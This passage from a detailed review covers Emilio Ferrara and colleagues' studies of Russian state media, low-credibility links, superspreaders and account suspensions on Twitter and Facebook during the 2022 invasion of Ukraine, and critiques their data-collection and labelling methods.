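# Emilio Ferrara's research on propaganda and disinformation about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

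## The research programme and its collection of tweets about the war

Emilio Ferrara is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how people and software manipulate public debate on social media. He and Emily Chen, also at USC, began recording tweets about Ukraine two days before Russia invaded the country in February 2022. Their collection grew to more than 570 million tweets. Several joint studies drew on the tweets and on data from Facebook to examine how widely people shared Russian state media and other unreliable sources, which accounts shared them, and what the platforms took down.

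Ferrara grew up in Sicily and first modelled Mafia syndicates and other criminal networks, then applied the same methods to malicious accounts online, according to USC Annenberg's profile *Emilio Ferrara fuses communications with computer science*. He joined USC's computer science department in 2015 and its communication school in 2020. Before the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated that software probably ran about 15% of the accounts discussing the vote, and he found that people shared posts from those accounts almost as readily as posts from other people. Federal investigators looking into Russian interference later cited the work. He now directs USC's HUMANS Lab, according to Tech Policy Press's profile *Emilio Ferrara*. His most frequent co-authors on the war are Francesco Pierri and Luca Luceri. Nikhil Jindal joined them to compare Facebook with Twitter, and Valerio La Gatta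 led the work on finding false claims, with Chiyu Wei among his co-authors.

### Terms and dates

Propaganda is communication meant to win support for a cause or a government, and it may be entirely true. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it believes it. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive. A bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. A troll, in this literature, is a person who posts under a false identity to inflame or steer a discussion, sometimes for pay, as employees of the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg did around the 2016 US election. State-affiliated media are outlets whose editorial line a government controls through funding, ownership or pressure. Russia's best known are the broadcaster RT and the news agency Sputnik.

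Researchers cannot determine intent from tweets alone, and they can check the truth of claims only one at a time. Ferrara's group mostly worked around both problems by classifying posts according to the websites they linked to, a shortcut known as source-based labelling. This method counts a link to an accurate RT weather report as Russian propaganda, but misses fabricated stories written in the tweet itself without a link.

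Russia recognised the breakaway "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk on 21 February 2022 and invaded on 24 February. On 28 February Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would restrict RT and Sputnik in the European Union, and Twitter began to label posts that linked to Russian state-affiliated sites. The EU's ban on the two outlets took effect on 2 March. On 4 March Russia's media regulator blocked Facebook and Twitter, so people in Russia needed a workaround such as a virtual private network to reach either. These measures all came within eight days of the invasion, so it is hard to separate the effect of any one of them from the effects of the others or of the course of the war itself.

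### How the collection worked

*Tweets in Time of Conflict* (Chen and Ferrara, 2022) describes a live collection of tweets that began on 22 February 2022. The researchers supplied a list of words to Twitter's streaming API, an interface that sent their program new tweets containing any of those words as users posted them. They took the words from trending topics and hashtags and asked knowledgeable colleagues for more. A separate interface for searching the archive let them fetch older tweets, but only 10 million a month.

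On the first day, the keyword list had 21 entries. Sixteen were in Latin letters, including *ukraine*, *putin*, *NATO*, *kyiv*, *moscow* and *KGB*. The other five were in Cyrillic and included the Russian word for Russia but not the one for Ukraine (Украина). Chen and Ferrara added that word on 1 March with eleven other entries, including more Ukrainian and Russian spellings, the Ukrainian flag emoji and *SlavaUkraini* ("glory to Ukraine"). For the first five days of the war, the live feed therefore missed tweets that used Украина but no other listed word. Chen and Ferrara searched the archive for these tweets and planned to add them to later releases.

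Even the longer list, published with the October 2022 release, is incomplete. The feed matched whole words, and nouns in both languages change their endings, but the list lacks *Украине*, the form used in Russian for "in Ukraine". It also has no word for "war" in any language, and no term for "special military operation", the Kremlin's name for the invasion.

Twitter also limited the feed to roughly 1% of all tweets on the platform. At first the researchers received a little over 4 million tweets a day, a ceiling they attribute to this limit, and the daily volume did not fall below it until around 12 March. Two other measurements are consistent with this ceiling. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020), a study of tweets about COVID-19, put the limit at 50 tweets a second, or 4.3 million a day. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) reported a near-complete count of 374,937,971 tweets for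 one day in September 2022, and 1% of that is about 3.75 million.

Nobody outside Twitter knows how many matching tweets the cap cut off. The best guide is *Is the Sample Good Enough* (2013), which compared tweets about Syria from the streaming API with those from the Firehose, Twitter's complete feed, over the same period. The streaming API returned 528,592 tweets and the Firehose returned 1,280,344. On an average day the stream carried 43.5% of the full volume, and its share fell when traffic rose. If the stream behaved the same way in 2022, the collection is missing the largest share of tweets on the busiest days, which matter most for studying war propaganda.

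The stream had already reached its cap, so adding keywords on 1 March could not enlarge it, and the new Ukrainian and Russian tweets displaced English ones. Chen and Ferrara saw the percentages of Ukrainian and Russian tweets jump. The EU ban followed one day later, so any before-and-after comparison using these tweets has to account for the change in sampling as well as the change in the law.

Collection stopped in late March 2023, after Twitter, by then under Elon Musk, changed its API. The paper's statistics are based on release v1.2, which contains 454,488,445 tweets from 22 February to 1 October 2022. Chen and Ferrara put the whole collection at over 570 million tweets. Their GitHub page, *Ukraine and Russia Conflict Tweet IDs*, gives a later count of 620,510,853 for release v1.5.

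In release v1.2, 70.65% of the tweets are in English, 2.19% in Russian and 1.76% in Ukrainian. Spanish, French, German and Italian are all more common than Russian. The proportions barely changed in v1.5. They can't be used to estimate who was talking about the war, because a mostly English keyword list finds mostly English tweets, and many Russian speakers were arguing on Telegram and VKontakte. The collection is good evidence about the English-language conversation on Twitter but weak evidence about the Russian and Ukrainian ones.

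### First findings

Chen and Ferrara call their analysis preliminary. They counted the websites that users linked to, retweets included, and looked at three of the 50 most common: RT.com, the video platform Rumble and the blog ZeroHedge. The rating site Media Bias/Fact Check lists Rumble as questionable and classes ZeroHedge as prone to conspiracy and pseudoscience. Links to RT spiked on the day of the invasion and links to Rumble spiked in early March, while links to ZeroHedge were the steadiest. Tweets linking to the three sites made up a small proportion of the total.

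The timing of the spike in RT links is fairly reliable. The collection's coverage of tweets was probably poorest on the day of the invasion, so the true peak is more likely to be higher than the recorded one than lower. It is less clear why people posted the links, since the count includes users who shared RT stories to mock them. Rumble links are even harder to interpret, because anyone can upload a video there and a researcher can learn almost nothing about its content from the address alone.

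In the paper's data, users in the United States retweeted users in Ukraine 9.11 times as often as they retweeted users in Russia. For quote tweets, in which a user adds a comment to someone else's post, the ratio was 3.34. It may be lower because people often quote a post to argue with it.

Some of that gap comes from the design. The search list included a Ukrainian patriotic slogan and the Ukrainian flag, but no slogan or symbol from the Russian side. The list also shaped the hashtag ranking, since eight of the fifteen most common hashtags were search terms. The location data is also unreliable. In the group's earlier work, fewer than 1% of tweets carried Twitter's own location data, so Chen and Ferrara relied on what users had typed into their profiles. Many people leave that field blank, enter a joke, or name a city they left years ago, and an account run from Moscow can claim to be in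 Ohio. The ratio also does not correct for how many tweets from each country were available to retweet, and Russia had blocked Twitter by the second week of the war.

Support for Ukraine was probably still more common on Twitter than support for Russia. *How does Twitter account moderation work* (Pierri, Luceri and Ferrara, 2022), a study of suspended accounts, cites an Indiana University investigation that found pro-Ukraine messages much more prevalent on the platform than pro-Russia ones. But the nine-to-one figure is specific to this keyword list and these profiles, and does not measure American opinion.

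### Why the dataset contains only numbers

Chen and Ferrara published the identification number of each tweet rather than the tweets themselves, with one file for every hour of the collection, because Twitter's developer policy restricted what anyone could share. Under a version that GWU Libraries quote in *Implications of changes in Twitter's Developer Policy* (2017), people sharing a dataset could "only distribute or allow download of Tweet IDs and/or User IDs". To read the tweets, other researchers "rehydrate" them by entering the numbers into a program such as Hydrator or Twarc, which retrieves the text, author and other details of each tweet from the platform.

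It fails for any tweet that its author has deleted or made private, and for every tweet from a suspended account. The restriction reasonably lets people withdraw what they said in public, but it is awkward for research on propaganda, because a second team can no longer inspect the posts that Twitter removed for breaking its rules.

A rival dataset indicates how large the loss may be. For *Invasion@Ukraine*, Pohl, Markmann and colleagues (2023) collected 8.7 million English tweets from 2.3 million accounts between 17 February and 3 March 2022, and checked twice whether each tweet was still available. About 10% had gone by mid-March 2022 and about 24% by January 2023. The losses were higher among tweets mentioning the false story that the United States ran bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. Between 28% and 45% of those posted on any given day from the invasion onward had gone by the second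 check. Some of these tweets may have been debunking the story, since the search went by keyword. Twitter's interface gave no reason for a tweet's absence, so Pohl and colleagues could not separate the platform's removals from users' own deletions. Whatever the cause, a team that rehydrates a collection late will tend to find less of this story than users saw in 2022.

The two collections suit different questions. Pohl and colleagues started live recording five days before Chen and Ferrara, used only three hashtags and left out retweets. They too reached the cap several times, but they argue that a short list should reach it later than Chen and Ferrara's long multilingual one, and that leaving out retweets let them capture more distinct tweets. They also offer vetted academics the text of tweets that are no longer available, with names disguised. Chen and Ferrara's collection covers thirteen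 months rather than two weeks, includes many languages, and keeps retweets, which are needed to study how a link spread or who spread it.

### Access to the data in 2026

No outside team can now repeat the Twitter studies exactly. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a later study of misinformation about the war, describes the first year after the invasion as also the last year in which Twitter's API was broadly available. Giglietto and Puschmann (2026), in *From the Wild West to the Walled Garden*, date the free, high-volume interface for academics to 2020–2023. Ferrara's project fell almost entirely within that period. Chen and Ferrara reported holding more than 500 gigabytes of raw data, so they could rerun their own analyses, but Twitter's terms barred them from sharing the files with anyone else.

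Retrieving the tweets from X, as Twitter is now called, depends mostly on money. After 2023 the company sold access in tiers. *X/Twitter*, a review by the Brazilian research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, reports that the largest tier with a list price gave 1 million posts a month for $5,000. In February 2026 X moved to charging per post. *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026* (Krysan, 2026), written for a company that sells an alternative, gives the rate as $0.005 for each post read. X caps these customers at 3 million posts a month, so retrieving the tweets for all 620 million IDs would take more than 17 years. It would cost up to $3.1 million, though somewhat less in practice because X charges only for posts it returns.

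Chen and Ferrara recommend a random sample, which is affordable. Three million tweet IDs would cost at most $15,000 and take a month. That is more than enough to estimate the mix of languages or the share of surviving tweets that link to RT. It is much less useful for reconstructing who retweeted whom, because a sample leaves out parts of most retweet chains.

European law may give researchers free access to X's data. The Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing such access, as Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) explain in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. An American team would not be excluded. Tech Policy Press reports in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article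 40* that the decision requires neither a university affiliation nor a base in the EU.

In July 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, that X would provide the data free of charge and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public posts. X has six months to comply, until January 2027. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, cites a tracker of applications in which X had granted nobody direct access. In February, however, a Berlin court ordered X to open its API to one organisation, Democracy Reporting International, until the end of June, as Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) recount in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. Free access would remove the cost of rehydration but would not recover deleted tweets.

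The obstacle is different for Facebook. Ferrara's group used CrowdTangle, a Meta-owned tool for downloading posts in bulk from public pages and groups. Meta closed it in August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which Bruns and Vodden (2026) assess in *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments*. Meta has told the US Senate that the library still covers pages and groups, along with comments and the profiles of people with many followers. Researchers at universities and some public-interest organisations can apply for access, but Bruns (2026) reports in *Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations* that journalists and independent researchers cannot.

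Approved users work inside a closed online environment and cannot export posts in bulk. The version hosted by Meta deletes their working data on the first of every month. Pohl and colleagues point out that Pierri and colleagues published neither their Facebook posts nor the post IDs, so a second team would have to repeat the keyword search and could find only posts that have survived since 2022. Bruns and Vodden found that researchers can combine only aggregate results across such closed systems. Anyone repeating the comparison of the two platforms would therefore have to analyse the Facebook data inside Meta's environment and the Twitter data outside it, then compare the totals.

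## How much Russian state media was shared on Facebook and Twitter, and by whom

In the first four months of 2022, about one in 400 posts about Ukraine on Facebook and Twitter linked to Russian state media. A handful of accounts, mostly the outlets' own, received most of the engagement with these posts. Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) made these estimates in *Propaganda and Misinformation on Facebook and Twitter during the Russian Invasion*, which compared tweets collected by Chen and Ferrara with Facebook posts.

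Their study covers 1 January to 24 April 2022. For Facebook, they searched CrowdTangle every week with more than 40 keywords in English, Russian and Ukrainian, and collected 19.5 million posts from 1.1 million public pages and groups. Those posts had received over 2.9 billion shares, comments and reactions such as likes. CrowdTangle did not cover personal profiles, so posts on them are missing. The researchers write that their repository holds the ID of every Facebook post they collected, but Pohl and colleagues reported that the researchers had not published the IDs.

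The Twitter dataset contained almost 250 million tweets from 15 million users. Tweets from 22 February onwards came from the live collection, and those from the preceding weeks came from a search of Twitter's archive in May 2022.

### Judging posts by the sites they link to

Pierri and colleagues counted a post as Russian propaganda if it linked to one of 24 Russian sites. They took 23 of the sites from a list that Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues published in *Challenges and Opportunities in Information Manipulation Detection* (2022), and they describe these sites as flagged for spreading unsubstantiated claims about the war. Park and colleagues actually sorted Russian news outlets by whether Twitter had labelled their accounts as state-affiliated. A fluent Russian speaker checked the list, but the team did not rate the accuracy of the articles. The list therefore identifies outlets that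 Twitter considered to be under state influence.

The remaining site, yandex.ru, is Russia's top search engine. Pierri and colleagues added it because of repeated reports that it indexed and promoted propaganda sites, but a link to it may lead only to search results or a map. They do not report how many links pointed to it, so its effect on the totals is unknown.

A post counted as low-credibility if it linked to a site in the Iffy Index, a list of over 600 unreliable news sites. Barrett Golding, who made the index, told RJI, a journalism institute at the University of Missouri, that he ignores political bias and includes only sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low or very low for factual reporting. For high-credibility content, the researchers picked ten widely shared outlets with high ratings, including the *New York Times*, Reuters, the BBC and the *Financial Times*. These are a small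 part of the reliable press, so the study understates how much reliable reporting people shared.

These labels count accurate RT articles as propaganda and miss any false claim made without a link, including those in photos and videos. The researchers also missed links that people had shortened with services such as bit.ly. In a separate collection of 17 million public tweets about the war, Park and colleagues found that only about 7% linked to an outside site. If the proportion was similar in Chen and Ferrara's dataset, more than 90% of its tweets had no outside link by which to label them.

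Researchers still use this method. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which relies on site ratings from the company NewsGuard, cites evidence that these ratings are stable over time and agree with other sets of ratings. It also cites evidence that people's trust ratings of news sites track the judgements of professional fact-checkers. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, uses an extended version of the Iffy list and treats its labels as measures of the publisher's credibility rather than of whether a claim is true. Its lists could label only about 2.2% of the posts, and the three lists in Pierri and colleagues' study cover about the same share of tweets.

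A harder problem is that people can mislead with accurate articles from reputable outlets. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, looked for mainstream articles that were popular with Twitter users who also shared fake news. These articles were significantly more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives found in misinformation. The data covers US voters from 2018 to 2021, so we can't tell from it how often this happened with the war in Ukraine. But someone could use an accurate *New York Times* report on Ukrainian corruption to argue that the country deserved to be invaded, and Pierri and colleagues would have counted that post as high-credibility.

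The method is easier to defend for Russian state media than for low-credibility sites. Propaganda can be true, so who controls an outlet matters more than whether a particular article is accurate. But the "low credibility" label is supposed to indicate false or misleading content, and one of the biggest sources with that label on Facebook was the *Daily Mail*, a mass-market British newspaper that publishes a lot of ordinary news.

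### Totals and daily shares

Pierri and colleagues report the following figures. The last two columns give the median across days, which is the share on a typical day.

| Links to | Posts or tweets | Share of all posts | Daily share before invasion | Daily share after invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: Russian propaganda | 51,269 | 0.25% | 0.62% | 0.15% |
| Facebook: low-credibility | 80,066 | 0.4% | 0.22% | 0.42% |
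| Facebook: high-credibility | 147,841 | 0.73% | 0.59% | 0.79% |
| Twitter: Russian propaganda | 567,587 | 0.2% | 0.52% | 0.16% |
| Twitter: low-credibility | 997,886 | 0.4% | 0.30% | 0.38% |
| Twitter: high-credibility | 3,949,774 | 1.6% | 1.30% | 1.55% |

Before the invasion, Russian state media was shared more than low-credibility sites on both platforms. On Facebook, it was shared about as much as the ten reputable outlets combined, though that comparison depends on how many outlets the researchers chose. After the invasion, it was shared much less than either group.

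Facebook users also responded less to Russian state media than to the other sources. Posts with Russian propaganda averaged about 99 interactions, compared with about 354 for posts with low-credibility content and 432 for those with high-credibility content. The average for all 19.5 million posts was about 149. These averages don't describe a typical post well, because a few very large pages received most of the interactions.

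After the invasion, Russian state media's share of interactions on Facebook fell more sharply than its share of posts. On a typical day before the invasion, it accounted for 0.62% of posts and 0.81% of all interactions. Afterwards, it accounted for 0.15% of posts and 0.06% of interactions. Low-credibility content's share of interactions rose from 0.30% to 0.95%, so the decline did not extend to unreliable sites in general.

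Pierri and colleagues write in their discussion that Russian propaganda and low-credibility content, which they together call misinformation, generated over 65 million interactions on Facebook. But their results add up to about 33 million. The lower figure is the one to use, since it comes with a breakdown.

### Whether the number of links fell

Pierri and colleagues often describe changes in the number of posts, but their figures are percentages of all posts about the war. Many more people began to write about Ukraine when the war started, so the percentage linking to Russian state media could fall even while the number of those links rose.

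On Twitter, the share of collected tweets linking to Russian state media fell by more than two-thirds, but the daily number of these links in the data probably at least doubled. The researchers give no daily link counts, so this is a rough estimate calculated here from their totals. They state that well over 90% of their tweets came from the live stream, which began on 22 February. That leaves fewer than 25 million tweets for the 52 days before it, or about 480,000 a day at most, and 0.52% of that is under 2,500 links a day. From 22 February, the stream supplied at least 3.5 million tweets on an average day, and 0.16% of that is roughly 5,600 links.

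Multiplying typical shares by average volumes gives a rough estimate of about 470,000 links over the whole period, reasonably close to the 567,587 that the researchers counted. The estimate may be low because medians give little weight to exceptional days, such as the day of the invasion, when RT links spiked. Park and colleagues also found that Russian state-affiliated outlets' own accounts became extremely active on Twitter after the war began.

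These figures do not establish how many links were on Twitter. The collection method changed two days before the invasion, which weakens any before-and-after comparison. Tweets from the earlier weeks came from an archive search in May 2022, which could not find tweets that had disappeared by then. Later tweets came from a live stream, which recorded them within moments but hit Twitter's cap in the busiest weeks. If the archive search ran under the same monthly limit as Chen and Ferrara's archive searches, it may have missed many tweets, in which case the true number of links before the invasion would be higher than the estimate.

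Twitter's own figure is about eight times the estimate of 5,600 a day. On 28 February the company said it had seen more than 45,000 tweets a day with links to Russian state-affiliated media since the invasion, according to Reuters' *Twitter will label, reduce visibility of tweets linking to Russian state media* (2022). Some of the gap is due to timing, since Twitter was describing the first few days of the war and the estimate is for a typical day over two months. Twitter could also see every tweet, including those on other subjects and those that the cap kept out of the stream, and it may have used a longer list of sites. The collection is so incomplete that it is a poor guide to the total number of links on the platform.

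Comparing Russian state media with other news avoids part of the problem, because the ratio doesn't depend on the total volume of tweets. For every 100 links to the ten reputable outlets, users in the Twitter data shared about 40 links to Russian state media before the invasion and about 10 afterwards. On Facebook the figure fell from about 105 to 19. If newcomers to the subject had merely diluted the conversation, the shares of all three kinds of content should have fallen, but the other two rose. The firmest conclusion the data supports is that Russian state media declined relative to other news on both platforms. The change in collection method could have distorted the Twitter ratio, but not the Facebook one.

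The number of links on Facebook probably fell, though by less than the fourfold drop in share. Russian propaganda's share over the whole period was 0.25%, much closer to the later figure of 0.15% than to the earlier 0.62%, so most of the posts, perhaps three-quarters, must date from after the invasion. In that case, the daily number of links fell by only about a third.

### The accounts behind the spread

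The researchers ranked accounts by how much response their links received and called the top ones superspreaders. On Facebook, the top 15 accounts generated over 80% of all interactions with Russian propaganda, and a different top 15 generated over 80% of those with low-credibility content. On Twitter, the top 15 received over 68% of retweets of Russian propaganda but only about 30% of retweets of low-credibility content. Pierri and colleagues summarise this as a handful of accounts generating 60–80% of the response to misinformation, but that range excludes their 30% figure for low-credibility content, which was more common on Twitter than Russian propaganda.

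Most of the superspreaders of Russian propaganda were the outlets themselves, promoting their own work. RT and the Spanish-language Sputnik Mundo were among the leaders on Facebook. The superspreaders of low-credibility content were more varied. On Facebook they included the *Daily Mail*, the website Bipartisan Report and the American conservative commentators Dan Bongino and Sean Hannity. Hannity was also on the Twitter list, along with ZeroHedge and the news account Breaking911.

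Twitter said that most of the Russian state media content on its platform came from individuals sharing links rather than from the outlets' own accounts, according to Axios' *Twitter will label all tweets with Russian state media links* (2022). This and the findings of Pierri and colleagues can both be true, because Twitter counted who posted the links, while Pierri and colleagues credited each retweet to the account that had posted the original. For example, if a thousand people retweeted a link from RT, Twitter would count a thousand individuals sharing it, while Pierri and colleagues would credit RT with a thousand retweets.

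Most of the leading accounts had a verified badge, which at the time meant the platform had confirmed who ran them. On a typical day, verified accounts earned 88% of Facebook interactions with Russian propaganda and 86% of those with low-credibility content. On Twitter, they earned 67% of retweets of Russian propaganda but under 19% of retweets of low-credibility content.

Some of the contrast between the platforms probably comes from differences in the data. Facebook's figures cover only public pages and groups, which favours large organisations, while Twitter's include anyone with a public account. Pierri and colleagues give no matching figures for the ten reputable outlets. Attention on social media is usually very uneven, so the top 15 accounts posting BBC and Reuters stories may well have earned a similar share of the response. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether unreliable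 content depends on a few accounts more than other news does.

Park and colleagues' data suggests that Russian state media did better relative to independent Russian outlets on the Russian network VKontakte than on Twitter. On Twitter, posts by state-affiliated outlets averaged about 11 retweets, while those by independent outlets averaged 60. On VKontakte, state-affiliated posts averaged 18,000 views and independent ones 10,000. A study limited to Facebook and Twitter misses most of the audience inside Russia.

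Pierri and colleagues suggest that platforms could reduce superspreaders' influence by removing their verified badges, ranking their posts lower or hiding them from other users. They did not test any of these measures. Ranking posts lower could work well against Russian state media, because a few easily identified official accounts get so much of the response. It would achieve less against low-credibility content on Twitter, where accounts outside the top 15 received about 70% of the retweets. Removing badges seems the weakest option, since RT's account really did belong to RT and its followers would still see its posts. The researchers add that money often motivates superspreaders, which may be true of commercial websites and commentators but does not explain government-run outlets well.

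### Political leaning

Pierri and colleagues also report that accounts sharing unreliable sites were more right-leaning than average. They measured this using scores for more than 19,000 websites, ranging from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The scoring method comes from *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), which compared how many registered Republicans and Democrats in the United States had shared each site on Twitter. A site shared mostly by Republicans gets a positive score, even if its articles are neutral.

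An account's score is the average score of the sites it linked to. The researchers included only accounts with at least ten links to scored sites, and called an account a spreader if it had at least ten links to sites on the relevant list. The median score was 0.03 for spreaders of Russian propaganda, 0.20 for spreaders of low-credibility content and −0.15 for all users.

The typical spreader of Russian propaganda had a political score close to zero. The 19,000 scores come from *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2020), in which Chen, Pacheco and colleagues calibrated the scale so that zero meant the political centre in the United States. Pierri and colleagues do not mention doing their own calibration. If zero means roughly the same in their study, these accounts were centrists in a conversation that leaned left. "More right-leaning than the average" is correct, but readers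 could easily take it to mean that American conservatives were the main people sharing RT.

The links that put an account in a group may also have helped to determine its score. Pierri and colleagues excluded links to social media platforms from the scores, but they do not mention excluding the sites on their own lists. If RT has a score, an account that shares only RT links receives that same score, which describes RT's American audience from years earlier. The same could happen with low-credibility sites: if Republicans shared most of them more often than Democrats did, sharing ten of them moves an account's score to the right by definition.

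A score based on American voters is also an odd way to measure a worldwide conversation. Most of the tweets were in English, but only about 16% of the Facebook posts were, and CrowdTangle could not identify the language of another 42%. The score classifies a Mexican reader of Sputnik Mundo or a German reader of RT by which Americans shared the same sites, which may have little to do with politics in Mexico or Germany. Chen and colleagues called their study US-centric and warned that research in other countries might reach different conclusions.

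The result for low-credibility content is easier to believe, at least for the United States. Chen and colleagues ran 15 automated accounts that behaved identically except for the first news source they followed. Those that started with the conservative site Breitbart News received almost 15% of their links from low-credibility sources, more than any other group. The experiment did not measure exposure to Russian state media.

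The published figures also probably contain an error, with one platform's median scores printed twice. The three medians are identical for Facebook and Twitter to two decimal places, which is very unlikely because the two datasets differ in language, size and the kind of account they cover. The researchers still hold their raw data and could correct this. They could also test for circularity by recalculating the scores without the sites on their lists.

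## What the platforms removed and how false claims can be found

Facebook and Twitter left most links to unreliable sites online. Pierri and colleagues checked the posts again on 15 October 2022, roughly six to nine months after users had published them. Only 8–15% of those linking to Russian propaganda or low-credibility sites had disappeared, which the researchers take as a sign that the platforms did too little. But other posts about the war disappeared almost as often, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the platforms did enough.

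### Removal rates and their baselines

CrowdTangle accepted only about six requests a minute, too few to check every Facebook post. Pierri and colleagues therefore drew four random samples of 10,000 posts each: one of posts linking to Russian propaganda, one of posts linking to low-credibility sites, one of posts linking to high-credibility sites, and one of posts of any kind. They counted a post as removed if CrowdTangle no longer returned it. By this measure, about 3,000 of the 40,000 posts had been removed.

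The researchers could check whether each tweet they had collected from Twitter's live stream was still public. They used a compliance tool that Twitter provided so that developers could find and delete stored copies of tweets that were no longer public. They left out tweets from their archive search because it had found only tweets that were still public when they ran it.

| Posts or tweets | Missing on Facebook | Missing on Twitter |
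|---|---|---|
| Linking to Russian propaganda | about 10% | 11.9% |
| Linking to low-credibility sites | just over 8% | just over 15% |
| Linking to high-credibility sites | not reported | about 11% |
| Any post about the war | about 7% | not reported |

On Facebook, posts linking to Russian propaganda disappeared about three percentage points more often than randomly chosen posts. For posts linking to low-credibility sites, the difference was about one point. These differences are small, but with samples of 10,000, chance is an unlikely explanation. On Twitter, links to Russian propaganda disappeared about one point more often than links to the ten reputable outlets, and links to low-credibility sites about four points more often.

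The platforms did not cause all of this excess, because people also delete their own posts and close their accounts. Pierri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include such cases. Someone who shared an RT story in January 2022 may well have regretted it by March and deleted the post. On Twitter, the researchers could have separated some of these causes with the batch compliance tool. According to Twitter's documentation, *Batch compliance*, the tool gave a reason for each missing tweet: the user had deleted it, deactivated the account or made it private, or Twitter had suspended the account. These reasons would have shown how much of the 11.9% came from suspensions, though not which rule an account broke.

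The word "only" in the headline finding also implies that the platforms should have deleted these posts. They had announced milder measures against Russian state media, with labels on Twitter and restrictions in the EU on Facebook. In this data, a tweet with a warning label counts as still available, and so does a link to a *Daily Mail* story that broke no rule.

On Twitter, posts with unreliable links seem to have disappeared less often than tweets overall, although Pierri and colleagues conclude that such links were more likely to disappear than random posts on both platforms. They report that almost 40 million of the streamed tweets were gone. *How does Twitter account moderation work*, a companion study that used the same collection, reports that the stream had delivered 230 million tweets by 28 April. About 17% of all tweets were therefore missing, compared with 11.9% for Russian propaganda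 and 15% for low-credibility sites.

The percentages for links are averages of daily rates, which can differ from the rate for a whole period, but probably not by this much. The 40 million may also include cases that the percentages leave out, such as tweets that had only lost their location data, which the compliance tool also lists. But 17% is plausible because it falls between the losses Pohl and colleagues measured in March 2022 and January 2023. If the total is right, tweets linking to unreliable sites were slightly more likely to remain online than the average tweet about the war.

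### Which accounts Twitter suspended

Spam might be one reason an average tweet vanished so often. Around the day of the invasion, researchers and journalists noticed a burst of new Twitter accounts, many of which Twitter soon suspended. Some suspected a coordinated effort to spread Russian propaganda. Pierri, Luceri, Chen and Ferrara examined these accounts in *How does Twitter account moderation work*, published in its final form in 2023. On 23 May 2022, less than a month after their data ended, they checked the status of all 15 million accounts that had tweeted about the war.

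Of those accounts, 863,017 were created during the study period, and Twitter suspended 121,548 of them, or 14%. It also suspended 167,175 older accounts, about 1.2% of the total. New accounts were therefore about 12 times as likely to be suspended as older ones.

The researchers ran the same analysis on tweets about the French presidential election of April 2022, where Twitter had suspended 8.8% of new accounts and, by the same arithmetic, about 0.65% of older ones, a ratio of about 13. The gap therefore does not point to anything peculiar to the war. New accounts are probably riskier in any large conversation, partly because older ones have already survived earlier rounds of enforcement. Account creation also jumped in both datasets around 26 April, when Musk announced his deal to buy Twitter, so a spike in new accounts can simply follow big news.

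The median lifespan of the new accounts that Twitter suspended was one day. The researchers wrote that Twitter did not disclose suspension dates, so they treated the last tweet in their data from or directed at an account as the end of its lifespan. (Twitter's documentation lists the suspension date among the data the compliance tool returned, so it is unclear why they needed a substitute.) An account that posted once about Ukraine and then spent three weeks advertising cryptocurrency would appear to have lasted a day. About a fifth of the suspended accounts had only one tweet in the data, so many accounts probably lasted longer than measured.

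Suspended accounts replied to other people much more than active accounts did and retweeted less. They also posted more often. Among accounts with at least ten tweets, the median gap between tweets was 6.4 hours for suspended accounts and 7.9 hours for active ones. Some of this difference reflects account age, since new accounts that stayed active posted every 6 hours, slightly more often than older accounts that Twitter suspended.

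Heavy replying is a good way to put an advertisement or an insult in front of strangers, and what the suspended accounts posted is consistent with that use. Hashtags for cryptocurrencies, such as *#babydoge* and *#shibainu*, were among their most common. Two annotators labelled 100 tweets from each of four groups (new and old accounts, suspended and active) without knowing which group a tweet came from, and did the same for the French data. They disagreed on 73 of the 800 tweets and settled those by discussion. Suspended accounts posted more spam and more harmful messages (abuse, hate speech and bullying) than active ones, and new suspended accounts posted the most spam.

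The researchers mention only briefly that they found no relevant differences between the websites that suspended and active accounts linked to most. This is the most useful result on propaganda, because if Twitter had been removing a large network that promoted Russian state media, RT or Sputnik should have stood out among the suspended accounts' links.

This does not rule out a propaganda campaign. Trolls can push a story without linking to anything, and the annotators had no label for false or pro-Kremlin content, so they could not have recorded it. On some days, new accounts that were later suspended sent each other unusual numbers of replies, which could equally indicate coordination or a spam network. The evidence fits cryptocurrency spam and abuse better than a propaganda operation, and the number of suspensions is a poor measure of Russian activity.

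The paper's methods section reports almost 2 million suspended users across the war and election datasets, but the results cover only 288,723 and 24,805, without explanation. The larger figure may include people who had closed their accounts or made them private, since the compliance tool also returned those accounts. If Twitter had suspended all 2 million, the reported rates of 14% and 1.2% could be much too low.

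Twitter's rules did little to explain the suspensions. In *Cracking the Code of Content Moderation*, an article published by Luceri's institute at USC, Luceri told Cohen that platforms often change their moderation strategies and do not explain how many violations lead to a suspension.

### Matching tweets to fact-checked claims

Removals and lists of websites do not show whether a particular tweet is false. La Gatta, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieving false claims on Twitter during the Russia-Ukraine conflict*, tried to find false claims directly, regardless of which site, if any, a tweet linked to. They took 83 English-language claims that fact-checkers such as Snopes and *USA Today* had judged false between 22 February and 1 March 2022, and searched for them in more than 2 million English tweets, excluding retweets, from the first two weeks of the collection.

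Their system has two steps. A first model detects whether a tweet discusses any of the 83 claims. If it does, a second model compares the tweet with each claim, scores how closely they match and sorts the claims by score. For example, if a tweet says that Putin has warned India to stay out of the conflict or face the consequences, the claim that Putin had threatened India over the Ukraine crisis should rank first. Both models are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with extra training on examples from the war.

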